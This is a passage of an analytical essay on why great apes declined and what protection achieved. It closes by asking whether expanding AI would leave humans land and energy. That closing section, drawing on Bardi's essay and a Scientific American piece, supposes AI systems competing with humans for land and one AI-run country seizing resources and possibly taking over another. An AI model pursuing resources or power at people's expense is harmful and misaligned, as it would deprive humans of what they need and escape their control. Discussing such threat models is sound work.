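The trend is uncertain, partly because teams had surveyed only 21 of the 59 sites more than once, so some of the change over time comes from comparing different places. The 95% intervals for Gabon, 95,667 to 242,293 gorillas in 2005 and 67,117 to 178,390 in 2013, overlap widely. The estimated losses are also nearly the same in all five surveyed countries, between 18.5% and 21.7%, which probably reflects a shared time trend in the model more than five separate findings.

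If the decline is real, plantations can have caused little of it, because governments had allocated less than 1% of the apes' range to oil palm. The difference between the two species also suggests hunting as a cause. Chimpanzee numbers showed no statistically significant change, although the interval for their total, 114,208 to 317,039, is wide enough that a decline could have gone undetected. Gorillas are easier to shoot than chimpanzees, which usually travel in small parties that scatter quickly. Gorillas move on the ground in groups of about ten, and the adult male tends to stand and defend the others. If a hunter kills him, the group may break up, and other males may then kill its infants.

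### Grauer's gorillas and the war in Congo

Grauer's gorilla, a subspecies of eastern gorilla that lives only in the Democratic Republic of Congo, numbered an estimated 16,900 in the mid-1990s. The Rwandan genocide of 1994 sent hundreds of thousands of refugees across the border, and a civil war followed from 1996 to 2003. Armed groups took over small mines deep in the forest. The miners and militiamen there were far from any village, so they hunted for food and preferred large animals because they provided more meat.

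Plumptre, Nixon and colleagues (2016), in *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate*, estimated that 3,800 Grauer's gorillas were left (95% interval 1,280 to 9,050), a fall of 77%. They had planned to survey 120 randomly chosen squares of forest but could safely reach only 40, so they added records from rangers, local patrols and other surveys. From these they mapped about 19,700 square kilometres where gorillas probably lived, and multiplied that area by an average density of 0.193 gorillas per square kilometre. At six of ten sites, the number of nests per kilometre had fallen by 82% to 100%.

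Five years later, *Changes in Grauer's gorilla (Gorilla beringei graueri) and other primate populations* (Plumptre, Kirkby and colleagues, 2021) raised the estimate to 6,800. New surveys had covered almost all of Kahuzi-Biega National Park and all of the neighbouring Oku Community Reserve (Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe, *New Grauer's Gorilla Population Estimate*). These two areas alone held 3,815 gorillas (WCS, *New Study Offers Hope for Critically Endangered Gorillas*), slightly more than the old estimate for the whole subspecies. Plumptre did not regard the higher estimate as a recovery. He told Salon (*An undercounted gorilla population yields hope for conservationists*, 2021) that numbers had been stable in the Oku region but had fallen in Kahuzi-Biega, where rebels had been present for 20 to 25 years.

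The new figure lies well within the old interval. Measured against the 1990s estimate of 16,900, it puts the decline at 60% rather than 77%. But the 1990s surveys missed some gorillas, perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 in the Tayna–Usala region, and including them would make the decline 62% to 64%.

Chimpanzees again declined less than gorillas. Strindberg and colleagues report that in surveyed areas of eastern Congo, the density of Grauer's gorillas fell by 87% and that of eastern chimpanzees by 22%. Hunting by armed men who needed meat is a better explanation than loss of forest, which would be expected to harm chimpanzees at least as much because they depend more on fruit trees.

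### Western chimpanzees and bonobos

The evidence from West Africa is harder to interpret. *The Critically Endangered western chimpanzee declines by 80%* (Kühl, Sop and colleagues, 2017) used 20 sites surveyed twice between 1990 and 2014, with 14 in Côte d'Ivoire, three in Guinea and three in Liberia. The researchers estimated the annual change in nests per kilometre at each site, averaged the results with more weight for larger populations, and compounded the average over 24 years. Two versions of the calculation gave declines of 77% and 83%, from which they derived the 80% figure. Nests had declined significantly at 12 of the 20 sites.

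The title states the decline with much more certainty than the data allow. In one version, the 95% interval for the annual decline runs from nearly zero to 35%. The largest population, with about 17,700 of the roughly 25,000 chimpanzees at the 20 sites, was in the Fouta Djallon highlands of Guinea and showed no significant change. If it was stable, an overall decline of 80% would mean that the other 19 sites held more than 100,000 chimpanzees in 1990, or about six per square kilometre. That is over four times the highest density that the published estimates imply for any of those sites. But the Fouta Djallon population may not have been stable, since the teams there walked only 62 kilometres in 1996 and could easily have missed a change.

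The local extinctions are better established. Kühl and colleagues list 11 parks and forest reserves in Côte d'Ivoire that have lost their chimpanzees, although the evidence for three of these is little more than informed guesswork. Chimpanzees have also gone from Benin and Togo, and probably from Burkina Faso. In Côte d'Ivoire, farmers cleared much of the forest, even inside reserves, so the effects of clearing are hard to separate from those of hunting. Liberia is a closer example of the empty forest. It has the largest rainforest population of western chimpanzees, and hunters kill them even inside protected areas. In Sapo National Park, the number of nests per kilometre fell significantly between surveys in 2009 and 2014.

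As with gorillas, the estimated number of western chimpanzees has risen without any sign that the population has grown. The 2017 study estimated about 35,000, based on surveys covering roughly 40% of the range. WCS's *Sweeping Census Provides New Population Estimate For Western Chimpanzees* reports 52,800, based on 58 sets of survey data and a model of the entire range. Nearly two-thirds of these chimpanzees live in Guinea, according to *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region*.

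There is no comparable trend estimate for bonobos, and the figures in *Abundance Annex* don't show whether they are declining, or how fast. The latest surveys estimated between 5,001 and 10,000 bonobos in the south of Salonga National Park in 2016–2018, and the same range in two other sectors of the park in 2016–2017. Lomako, a reserve farther north, had between 1,001 and 5,000 in 2015. Most other sites have only older figures, some from before 2005.

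| Apes | Area and period | Method | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas and chimpanzees | Gabon, 1981–1983 to 1998–2002 | nest groups per kilometre, extended by a model | down 56% | Walsh and colleagues |
| Western lowland gorilla | 59 sites in five countries, 2003–2013 | nest counts and range-wide model | 361,919 in 2013, down 19.4% since 2005 | Strindberg and colleagues |
| Central chimpanzee | same surveys | same method | 128,760, no significant change | Strindberg and colleagues |
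| Grauer's gorilla | eastern Congo, 1994–1995 to 2011–2015, with new surveys to 2019 | nest counts, patrol records and map of likely range | 16,900 to 3,800, later revised to 6,800 | Plumptre and colleagues |
| Western chimpanzee | 20 sites in three countries, 1990–2014 | two nest surveys per site | down 80%, very uncertain | Kühl and colleagues |
| Bonobo | single sites, latest 2016–2018 | site surveys | no trend available | *Abundance Annex* |

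### Ebola and human viruses

Minkébé, in northern Gabon, is a forest of about 32,000 square kilometres with few people and no roads. In 1991, researchers walking 20 kilometres of survey lines there found 75 groups of ape nests. In 2000, Walsh and colleagues found 91 groups in more than 2,700 kilometres, about 99% fewer per kilometre. They covered most of that distance on reconnaissance walks, where researchers usually find fewer nests than on survey lines, but this can't explain a hundredfold difference.

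Ebola almost certainly caused most of the loss. Gabon had four well-documented human epidemics after 1994, all in the northeast, and hunters described finding many dead apes in Minkébé. Apes were unexpectedly scarce in other remote parts of central and northeastern Gabon, even though elephant dung was about as common there as in the late 1980s, which suggests little hunting.

At Lossi, in the Republic of Congo, researchers knew 143 gorillas individually before Ebola arrived. After exhaustive searches, they found only seven alive. Mongabay's *Ebola outbreaks kill 25% of world’s gorillas* (2006) reports that Magdalena Bermejo and colleagues later estimated from survey lines that the outbreaks of 2002 and 2003 killed 95% of the gorillas and 77% of the chimpanzees there.

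The headline figure, that Ebola killed 25% of all gorillas, is much more speculative. Strindberg and colleagues found that Ebola had affected about 8% of the western lowland gorilla's range, where their model predicts nest density 75% below that of comparable unaffected forest. At that rate, the virus could have killed a quarter of all gorillas only if about a third of them lived on that 8%. Some of the affected forests were exceptionally rich, but the affected area as a whole would have needed more than four times the average density.

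Ebola fits the warning poorly because it killed apes in some of the forest that people used least, and it did not need roads or cleared fields to spread. Human use matters afterwards, because hunting slows recovery. Even without hunting, a gorilla or chimpanzee population may need 75 to 131 years to recover fully from an outbreak.

Apes catch respiratory viruses from people. *Effects of Epidemic Diseases on the Distribution of Bonobos* explains that apes and humans are closely related enough to share many diseases, and that a mild infection in one species can be severe in another. Viruses that cause ordinary colds in people have killed chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire's Taï National Park, where researchers follow the animals at close range. The researchers wanted the chimpanzees to live, and their presence helps to keep poachers away. These infections are the clearest case of unintended harm,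 but no survey shows how much they have contributed to the decline of any species.

### The human footprint model

Each of these studies covers one region or subspecies. In *Range‐wide indicators of African great ape density distribution*, Ordaz‐Németh, Sop and colleagues (2021) looked for factors that predict ape density across Africa. They collected population estimates from 156 surveyed sites, 24 of which had no apes. Surveyors rarely visit places where they expect to find none, so the researchers added 134 sites that they assumed had no apes, because conditions looked very unsuitable or earlier reports had recorded none.

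They then tested seven predictors: the human footprint, the amount of intact forest, national income, corruption, the share of Muslims in the population (as a rough measure of taboos against eating apes), rainfall in the driest month, and elevation. They also allowed for the year of each survey. The human footprint is an index of human pressure that combines population density, night lighting, farmland, built structures and access by road, among other things. It turned out to be the strongest of the seven. In simplified form, the fitted relationship is:

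ln D = a − 0.671F + other terms

D is the number of apes per square kilometre, a is a constant, and F is how far a site's footprint lies above the average, measured in standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Raising F by one multiplies D by e^−0.671, or about 0.51, so a site one standard deviation above the average would have about half the ape density of an average site if other conditions were the same.

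The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their data, the 95% interval for the coefficient ran from −2.74 to −0.74, which does not include the estimate of −0.671. That interval corresponds to a density 52% to 94% lower for each standard deviation. Intact forest had no statistically significant effect, as one would expect if hunters had killed off the apes in some of it.

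The correlation compares places and does not follow any of them over time. People may have settled more densely in areas that already had few apes, for example because the forest there was drier. Accounting for rainfall and elevation reduces this problem but does not remove it. The choice of the 134 extra sites could also have strengthened the correlation, if places unsuitable for apes tended to have many people. The footprint data came from 2009 and the surveys ran from 2000 to 2015, so at some sites the researchers measured the supposed cause after the effect.

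Even if human pressure reduced ape numbers, a combined index cannot show how. Apes near a new road might have lost their food, caught a disease or been hunted. The researchers had no direct continent-wide data on hunting or disease, but their model's errors suggest both were important. It predicted far too many apes in Liberia, which has a lot of forest and a fairly low human footprint for West Africa but also heavy poaching. It also overestimated numbers in the part of northeastern Gabon that Ebola had struck. The predictions for the Central African Republic, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo were so high that the researchers left them out.

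Comparisons are better evidence of cause when fewer other factors differ. The collapse at Minkébé happened in one forest within nine years. Roads had opposite effects on gorillas depending on whether there were guards, and in eastern Congo gorillas declined far more than chimpanzees during the same war. None of these was a controlled experiment, but together they are good evidence that hunting and Ebola can remove most of the apes from a forest that is still standing.

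### How much of the decline was deliberate?

According to premise 2 of the warning, the apes declined when people began using their land, though people did not set out to eliminate them. No one has worked out how much of the decline each cause accounts for, and the balance differs by region. Even the starting numbers are guesses. For chimpanzees, *Human-Borne Pathogens* gives about 1 million at the beginning of the 20th century, while *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* gives a historical total of 1 to 2 million.

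Deliberate killing was probably the main cause of the decline in Grauer's gorillas. In western equatorial Africa, hunting and Ebola together account for most of the recent decline, and forest clearing for relatively little. In Côte d'Ivoire and Borneo, clearing was a major cause alongside hunting. On Sumatra, clearing alone does not seem to explain the recent decline. People shooting apes on purpose therefore caused a large part of the overall decline, and probably the larger part for African gorillas, so it was not mainly a side effect of people using land for something else.

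Kühl and colleagues report that hunters kill western chimpanzees mainly for food, sometimes in retaliation for damaged crops, and occasionally to take infants for sale. A farmer who shoots a chimpanzee for raiding his crops wants to be rid of that animal, but he has no reason to care what happens to chimpanzees in the next country. The second half of premise 2 therefore holds for species, though not always for individual apes.

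The killing also depended heavily on land use. Loggers built the roads that hunters used, and mines brought hungry men into remote forest. The hunters killed gorillas deliberately, but the deaths were a side effect of the logging companies' work.

The first half of premise 2 needs more correction. Ebola reached forests that people hardly used, so human use was not necessary for a collapse. Elsewhere, apes declined even on land that nobody had converted or wanted for farming, because a road or a mine had made it easy for hunters to reach them.

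## What deliberate protection has achieved

The hopeful argument depends on its premise 3, that apes survive in good part because humans care whether they exist and make some sacrifice to keep forest for them. The best evidence for this is the mountain gorilla, which lives in two small forests. The land around one of them has up to 820 people per square kilometre, yet the number of gorillas in that forest has more than doubled since 1981.

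### Counting mountain gorillas

One population of mountain gorillas lives in the Virunga Massif, a range of volcanoes where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet. The other lives in Uganda's Bwindi Impenetrable National Park and the neighbouring Sarambwe reserve in Congo.

| Year | Virunga Massif | Bwindi (with Sarambwe in later counts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 275 | |
| 1981 | 254 | |
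| 1989 | 320 | |
| 1997 | | 300 |
| 2003 | 380 | |
| 2006 | | 340 |
| 2010 | 480 | |
| 2011 | | 400 |
| 2015–2016 | 604 | |
| 2018 | | 459 |
| 2025 | | not yet published |

*Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) gives the Virunga figures up to 2003, and *Virunga 2015-2016 Surveys* (Hickey, Granjon and colleagues, 2019) gives the later two. The first two counts for Bwindi come from Scientific American, and the next two from UC Davis' *Mountain Gorilla Numbers on the Rise*. The counts of 604 and 459 add up to the world total of 1,063. In 2018 the IUCN moved the subspecies from Critically Endangered to Endangered. Teams searched Bwindi again in 2025, and the gorilla conservation programme IGCP (2025) expected results in 2026.

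Part of the Virunga increase comes from more thorough searching. Teams followed fresh trails to nests and collected dung, from which geneticists identified individual gorillas. The totals also included the gorillas that staff already monitored every day. Teams swept the forest once in 2010 and twice in 2015–2016. One of the later sweeps found 130 unmonitored gorillas and the other found 134, but together they found 186 different animals. With a single sweep, the total would have been about 550. The comparable figure for 2010 is 458, because the published 480 includes an allowance for animals the teams had missed. On this basis, the population grew by about 3% a year, compared with the 4.7% that Hickey and colleagues report.

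Nearly all of this growth came from the monitored groups. They grew from 352 gorillas to 418 even though 39 of their members left for unmonitored groups and only two moved the other way. Counting the net 37 who left with their original groups raises the monitored groups' growth to about 4.4% a year. It also turns the unmonitored groups' apparent growth, which was only about 26 gorillas between two single-sweep counts, into a decline.

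### Daily guards and vets

The monitored gorillas are habituated, meaning repeated harmless contact has accustomed them to people. Staff stay with each group throughout the day, and vets treat its members for life-threatening wounds and illnesses. Unhabituated gorillas in the same forest receive only what Robbins and colleagues call conventional conservation, such as patrols, law enforcement and projects for nearby villages. The researchers compared the two sets using records from 1967 to 2008.

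The number of habituated gorillas rose from 30 to 339 over that period, partly because people habituated another 122. After adjustment for these additions and for movement between groups, habituated gorillas increased by 4.1% a year while the others declined by 0.7%. The habituated gorillas did better in all five intervals between censuses.

Vets treated habituated gorillas 42 times for snare wounds, 42 times for respiratory disease and 28 times for other problems. If every case had been fatal, the habituated groups would have grown by only 2.2% a year. Veterinary care therefore explains at most 40% of the gap in growth rate between habituated and unhabituated gorillas. Robbins and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to better protection from poachers, though they inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not measure it directly.

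The comparison has several weaknesses. Nobody chose at random which groups to habituate, and those easiest to reach may also have been safer. Poachers might have avoided the guarded groups and gone after the others, which would exaggerate the benefit of guarding for the population as a whole. Or staff following a habituated group may have removed snares that would have caught its neighbours, which would hide some of the benefit. The numbers of unhabituated gorillas come from occasional censuses, so their growth rate is less certain. Several of the researchers also worked for the parks or the veterinary programme.

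Differences in food don't seem to explain the gap. Females in habituated groups showed no significant difference in breeding success across a wide range of food densities and group sizes, and the unhabituated groups fell within the same range. The gap was nearly five percentage points a year and in the same direction in every interval, which is hard to explain unless the guards and vets were responsible for most of it.

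The study cannot show what would have happened without protection, because even the unhabituated gorillas were heavily protected. The Virunga parks employed more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the global average. That is at least 225 people for a population of about 380 gorillas at the 2003 census. Staffing the Sumatran orangutan's range at the same density would take more than 9,000 people. Orangutans would also recover more slowly. The habituated gorilla groups' growth of 4.1%, achieved with veterinary help, is about twice the maximum for a wild orangutan population.

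Tourism pays for much of this. Nearly 20,000 people visited Rwanda's habituated groups in 2008 and brought the park service about $8 million. Conservation organizations fund many of the other staff, and their money matters most when fighting keeps tourists away.

But tourists can also bring disease. They are supposed to stay at least seven metres from the gorillas, which is difficult when a gorilla approaches in thick vegetation. Respiratory disease killed 16 habituated gorillas during the study, although nobody knows whether people infected them. An assessment in Uganda and Rwanda found gaps in the enforcement of visitor rules, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). The assessment drew on responses from 250 people, including tourists, tour operators, park managers and local residents.

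The recovery may slow as the forests fill up. Research cited in *Population dynamics of western gorillas at Mbeli Bai* found that groups in part of the Virungas became more crowded and infanticide rose five-fold, which accounted for more than half of a fall in population growth. *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif* found more parasitic worms where gorillas lived at higher density. The gorillas have little room to spread because farms and villages surround both forests.

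### Guards in other forests

Few apes get anything like this much care, so it is more useful to test whether ordinary guards help. Tranquilli, Abedi-Lartey and colleagues, in *Lack of conservation effort rapidly increases African great ape extinction risk*, collected records from 1990 to 2009 for 109 areas in 16 African countries. Some were parks, and others were managed for timber or water. All had apes at the beginning, but by the last survey apes had vanished or nearly vanished from 14, in Ghana, Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire.

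For each area, the researchers calculated the share of years with guards, with support from a conservation group, with tourism and with a research station. Apes were more likely to survive where any of these had been present for longer. Guards and conservation groups predicted survival clearly better than tourism and research did.

With only fourteen losses, it is hard to separate the effects of four activities that tend to occur together. Tourists and researchers also have little reason to stay once the apes have gone, so in some places their absence may be a result of the loss rather than a cause. And because the study recorded only whether apes were present, a park that lost nine-tenths of its chimpanzees would still count as a success. But the study also counted unpaid or badly equipped guards the same as good ones, which probably hides some of the benefit of good guarding. *Protected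 Areas in Tropical Africa* found that threats were lower where guards had been present continuously, but not where there were more guards. Guards' pay, training and motivation may matter more than their number.

Legal protection without effective guards achieves much less. Plumptre and colleagues found that the number of Grauer's gorillas in the lowland part of Congo's Kahuzi-Biega National Park fell by 86.6% between the mid-1990s and 2011–2015. *Ivory Coast without ivory*, a study of elephants, reports that most park staff in Côte d'Ivoire fled when civil war began in 2002. Thousands of migrants moved into parks and forest reserves, where they grew cocoa and hunted, although settling in the parks was still illegal. Taï National Park, which kept its elephants, had international support throughout the war.

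Even where apes survive in a park, the park may not be the reason. *Primates in peril* notes that governments worldwide have tended to put protected areas on land that is cheap to protect and that few people want to convert. Apes might have survived in some of these places anyway. The studies above account for human population density, but density is a poor measure of what a logging or palm oil company would pay for the land. Better evidence comes from the gorilla surveys in western equatorial Africa, which found fewer gorillas near roads in unguarded forest but more near roads in guarded forest.

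A logging company wanted the forest of the Goualougo Triangle, in the north of the Republic of Congo, but research on the apes there helped to persuade the company and the government to spare it. The Triangle is now a research site inside Nouabalé-Ndoki National Park. Mondika, another research site about 30 kilometres away, was also once part of a forestry area. Scientific interest saved forest there that had commercial value, which is what premise 3 requires. It is much harder to find out how often researchers asked for a forest and failed to get it.

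### A billion dollars for orangutans

Governments, companies, communities and conservation groups spent about $1.16 billion (inflation-adjusted) on orangutan conservation between 2000 and 2019, or roughly $500 a year for each orangutan alive in 2015. In *Effectiveness of 20 years of conservation investments in protecting orangutans*, Santika, Sherman and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate what this money achieved in Sumatra, Indonesian Borneo and Sabah.

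The researchers divided the orangutans' range into squares of 25 square kilometres and modelled the probability that each one contained orangutans. To estimate the benefit of an activity such as patrolling, they compared this probability with the model's prediction without that activity. They then divided the benefit by the activity's cost. In Indonesian Borneo, for example, protecting habitat cost $252 per square kilometre a year, or $6,300 per square. It improved the probability by 13% over five years, or about 21% for every $10,000 of annual spending.

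| Region | Activity | Improvement over five years | Annual cost per km² | Improvement per $10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian Borneo | habitat protection | 13% | $252 | 21% |
| Indonesian Borneo | patrols | 3.6% | $155 | 9.4% |
| Sabah | habitat protection | 8.7% | $664 | 5.3% |
| Sabah | patrols | 12% | $1,303 | about 4% |
| Sabah | public outreach | 7.4% | $491 | 6.1% |
| Sumatra | habitat protection | 16% | $734 | about 9% |
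| Sumatra | patrols | 12% | $302 | 16% |

The two approximate figures in the last column are derived from the other columns. Protecting habitat is the best use of money in Indonesian Borneo, where land and labour are cheap. Patrols are better value on Sumatra because land costs much more there.

Despite these efforts, the average probability of finding orangutans fell by about 20% between 2000–2004 and 2015–2019, so the benefits in the table are losses avoided. Voigt and colleagues estimated a much larger decline, with Borneo's orangutans falling by half over nearly the same period. Santika and colleagues averaged over the range that orangutans occupy now, which may leave out places where they have disappeared.

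The estimated benefits depend on a scenario nobody could observe. The model used distance from a project as a proxy for its effect and weighted every activity in a square equally, regardless of the effort behind it. If conservation groups chose forests where orangutans were already relatively safe, the estimated benefits could include an advantage that existed before the projects started. Many of the researchers also work for organisations that protect orangutans. The ranking of activities within a region is therefore more useful than the exact percentages.

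Still, very few conservation programmes have had even this much scrutiny. Erik Meijaard, one of the researchers, told Mongabay in *How many orangutans does 1 billion save* (2022) that people in his field can feel they should just try anything, and he argued for more cool-headed evaluation. *A Severe Lack of Evidence Limits Effective Conservation of the World's Primates* suggests that the Arcus Foundation and the US Fish and Wildlife Service could learn much more about what succeeds, at little expense, if both required recipients to evaluate their work in the same way. The two donors awarded about $18 million for ape conservation and research in the 2019 fiscal year.

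### Where custom forbids killing apes

Some communities leave apes alone because of customs much older than conservation law. At Bossou, in Guinea, tradition connects the chimpanzees with the villagers' ancestors. Around Wamba, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, people traditionally did not eat bonobos. Such customs need no donor funding and can protect apes where rangers never patrol.

Taboos against hunting apes, however, bind only the people who hold them. During Congo's wars, armed men and others who did not share the taboo hunted bonobos around Wamba. Roads and mines can also bring in outsiders who hunt. Apes that have lived for generations beside tolerant villagers may then be unusually easy to shoot. The taboos can also weaken within a community, as young people give up old beliefs or find that a hunter from the city will pay for meat.

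People around the Virungas do not traditionally eat gorillas. Robbins and colleagues think this, along with the money the gorillas brought in, helped the mountain gorillas survive the fighting of the 1990s and later. Grauer's gorillas, which armed men in eastern Congo did hunt for food, declined by about 60% over a similar period. Eating habits alone can't explain the difference, because the mountain gorillas also had far more guards.

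The custom of not eating gorillas did not stop every killing either. People killed 26 habituated gorillas in the Virungas between 1967 and 2008. Militias shot fifteen, and three died in snares set for other animals. Villagers or poachers killed the other eight for reasons that included taking infants for sale, stopping crop raiding and, despite the custom, getting meat. A taboo on eating gorillas removes only one reason for killing them. Snares are also still common. Survey teams destroyed 384 of them in the Virungas in 2015–2016 and found a dead gorilla in one.

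### How many apes protection reaches

Published figures for the share of apes living in protected areas range from under a fifth to 100%, mainly because they cover different sets of apes.

| Apes | Share inside protected areas |
|---|---|
| Mountain gorillas | all |
| Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans | about 82% |
| Orangutans in Sabah | about 40% in 2007, over 70% by 2020 |
| Orangutans in Indonesian Borneo | about half |
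| Western gorillas and central chimpanzees | about 20% |
| Western chimpanzees | about 17% |

Sabah's government increased the protected share of the state's land from 12% to nearly 30% by drawing new boundaries around forest where orangutans already lived. This may explain why *The Costs of Exclusion*, the earlier source, puts about 60% of the state's orangutans outside protected areas, while Santika and colleagues put more than 70% inside. The number of orangutans did not rise as protection expanded. *The Costs of Exclusion* gives 11,000 for the state, and the aerial surveys of 2014–2017 gave about 9,600.

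Applying these shares to the earlier population estimates suggests that about a quarter of the apes in the table live in protected areas. This rough estimate leaves out bonobos, Grauer's gorillas and two subspecies of chimpanzee. The share is low because western gorillas and central chimpanzees greatly outnumber the apes that protected areas cover better.

Apes inside a park can also lack protection, as the losses in Kahuzi-Biega show. Guards protect some apes outside parks, especially in well-run logging concessions. *Primates in peril* lists both certified concessions and protected areas as places with intact forest and little human pressure.

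Premise 3 is therefore true of mountain gorillas and probably of many apes in guarded forests elsewhere, but it is a poor explanation for why most other apes survive. They survive mainly because few hunters have reached them yet, nobody has found a profitable use for their forest, or people living nearby tolerate them.

### Why people protect apes

People who protect apes have mixed motives, and the hopeful argument depends on counting more than one of them as caring. A Rwandan park manager may value the $8 million from tourism, while a donor abroad may simply want gorillas to exist. The two motives are connected because tourists pay to see animals that fascinate them. But a government that protects gorillas only for the income has a reason to stop if visitors go elsewhere.

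Tourist income can be a strong motive for protecting gorillas while it lasts. Mitani and colleagues report that only one mountain gorilla died because of the fighting in Rwanda's civil war and genocide of 1990–1994. Both sides kept away from the gorillas' forest, they report, probably because the winner would inherit the tourist revenue. The militia shootings counted by Robbins and colleagues are consistent with this, because they cover four decades and three countries. In Uganda, villages near the gorillas receive a share of the revenue, and an official told Xinhua that this makes people less likely to see the animals as a threat.

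Tourism could not do the same for most apes. Mitani and colleagues doubt that it would work in most protected areas, and even where it works, visitors strongly prefer some apes to others. Bwindi also has chimpanzees, but nobody had counted them systematically until 2025, when the park was on its sixth gorilla census (Uganda Wildlife Authority, 2026).

People who will never see an ape give money out of sympathy. Mitani and colleagues explain that philanthropic foundations provide most of the funding for great ape conservation. But people often sympathise with individual animals, and spending money on individuals may not help the species most. In Indonesian Borneo, rescue and rehabilitation took 18% of orangutan spending, more than any activity except habitat protection. Moving and releasing orangutans was the region's most expensive activity per square kilometre. Santika and colleagues warn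 that many of these animals die and that the benefits are uncertain.

Law by itself is a weaker motive for protecting apes, because governments often lack the rangers, money or political will to prosecute offenders. It helps mainly when somebody with another reason to protect apes pays for enforcement.

### What field researchers want to change

In an article accepted by *Nature Human Behaviour* in December 2023, Mitani and colleagues argue that current conservation methods are failing, since all seven great ape species are still declining. The nine researchers, who have more than 200 years of combined experience with great apes, want to keep protected areas and improve enforcement, but also to do much more work in the farmland and logged forest where most apes live.

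The researchers mainly argue that people will tolerate apes in the long run only if they benefit from having them nearby. The Bulindi project in Uganda shows how this might work. It encourages farmers to grow coffee, which chimpanzees ignore, and gives them fast-growing trees so that they need less wood from the forest. It also provides efficient stoves, and wells away from the streams that chimpanzees use. For other areas, the researchers propose paying communities to keep forest, offering health care linked to conservation, certifying timber companies that accommodate apes, and setting up a permanent trust fund.

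Because human infections have killed many apes at research sites, some ape researchers ask whether scientists need to watch apes at close range at all. Camera traps, sound recorders, drones and DNA from dung could replace some direct observation. If infections keep reducing ape numbers, these researchers would consider a moratorium on habituating new groups for research or tourism. Human infections are still a danger to apes. *Outbreaks of human respiratory syncytial virus in wild gorillas* concerns gorillas in the group of parks that includes Nouabalé-Ndoki.

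This proposal is hard to reconcile with the results from the Virungas, where the gorillas that people watched most closely did best. Robbins and colleagues estimated that eliminating deaths from respiratory disease would have raised the habituated groups' growth from 4.1% to 4.5% a year, a small gain compared with the gap of nearly five percentage points between them and the unhabituated groups. For mountain gorillas, daily contact has almost certainly prevented more deaths than it has caused. The balance could easily be different for chimpanzees at a site with no vets and few poachers, but a general ban on habituation would be hard to justify from the present evidence.

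Mitani and colleagues also say that people should value apes' lives as highly as their own and try to save every wild ape. Yet they expect many populations, perhaps most, to keep declining, and accept that conservationists are already choosing which to save and which to give up. They also think it would be hypocritical to ask poorer countries not to use their natural resources.

### No say over the land

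Protection leaves every decision with people. An ape cannot own forest, object to a road or take a company to court, so it depends on people to do these things. Russell had this dependence in mind, and successful conservation does not reduce it. The Sabah government created its new reserves without having to buy much land, and a later government could decide to use some of them for something else. At Tripa, companies with government permits cleared much of the swamp's forest even though a presidential decree had already placed the swamp in a conservation area.

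Recovery can even increase the gorillas' dependence on protection. In its first assessment of eastern gorillas' recovery, the IUCN gave mountain gorillas a score of only 25% and warned that their gains could quickly reverse without continued protection (Senckenberg, *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas*, 2026). Habituated gorillas have largely lost their fear of people, which makes them easier for both vets and poachers to approach. And because all mountain gorillas live inside parks surrounded by farms, they have no unused forest to retreat to if the guards leave.

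## Whether expanding AI would leave humans land and energy

Mountain gorillas survive because people guard them, but many other apes survive because nobody has yet found a use for their forest. Some writers hope that humans could live beside AI in the second way, on land it has no use for. Machines don't eat or breathe, so an AI that drew its power from deserts or from space might have little reason to take farmland. This hope is attractive because it doesn't require AI to care about humans or need anything from them, but it holds only if AI never competes for what humans need, however much it grows.

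### Bardi's treeline

*The Limits to AIs* (2026), an essay the Italian chemist Ugo Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude, gives the most developed version of the argument. Bardi starts from Gause's experiments on competing *Paramecium* species and treats humans and AIs as rivals for sunlit land. Humans use most of their land to grow food, and he thinks AIs would get most of their electricity from solar panels. Because AIs would be the more efficient competitor, he warns that humans risk being "paneled out". In his extreme case, panels would cover the whole Earth and nothing living would survive.

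Bardi thinks a natural boundary, like the treeline on a mountain, could prevent this. Trees usually outcompete grass by shading it, but at high altitude the cold slows the movement of nutrients between their roots and leaves, so grass grows there without competition from trees. For AI, the boundary would depend on where solar panels work well. They work best on flat, dry, sunny land such as the Sahara, the Atacama and the Gobi, where few people have ever lived. They do badly in wet tropical forest, where clouds block about half the light and humidity damages the equipment, and at latitudes above 60 degrees, where the sun is low. Bardi estimates that 30% to 40% of the world's ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people.

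Bardi accepts that AIs could still cover the poorer land, so his argument also depends on their expanding into outer space. A solar panel in space at Earth's distance from the Sun receives 1,360 watts per square metre without interruption, while the best sites on the ground average about 200. He estimates the practical advantage of space at ten to fifteen times and expects AIs to concentrate their investment there. They could get silicon and aluminium from the Moon, though they might still mine Earth for copper. Humans would keep the temperate and polar regions, but he expects them to be fewer and to live with simpler technology because few minerals would be left to mine.

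Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* (2023) offers the simpler hope that people might persuade machines to mine the outer planets and leave Earth alone, since humans need oxygen and organic food and machines do not. As a precedent, the essay cites bacteria, which survived after animals and plants evolved. Some went on living much as before, and others moved into the guts of animals.

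If AIs and humans needed different things, they would compete less, but AIs would also have one less reason for restraint. A machine that doesn't need oxygen doesn't need to keep the air breathable. The essay describes two future countries run by AI, one devoted to its human inhabitants and the other to acquiring resources and better technology. The second grows stronger and might take over the first. If AIs compete like this, the one least willing to leave land unused could decide how much is left for people.

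### Land that nobody wants yet

Bardi cites chimpanzees and bonobos in support of his argument. He writes that they keep a foothold in African forests because they were never in direct competition with humans, who have no wish to live in trees. These apes and humans do have separate niches, but people still cleared much of the chimpanzees' forest and hunted them in much of what remained, so the example better supports the opposite conclusion.

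Ape forest often lost its protection when technology or demand changed. Farmers had little use for deep peat until companies could drain it for oil palm, and remote hills became valuable when prospectors found ore in them. A century ago, the swamp at Tripa would have seemed safe for apes because the land was worthless to people.

Bardi's boundary could move for the same reasons. It is based on roughly today's solar panels, but better ones might make cloudy land worth covering, and long cables could connect remote sites. AIs could also use the wind and geothermal energy that he suggests for humans in the north. Some data centres are already north of his boundary. Facebook opened one in 2013 at Luleå in Sweden, just south of the Arctic Circle, where the air is cold and hydroelectric power is plentiful.

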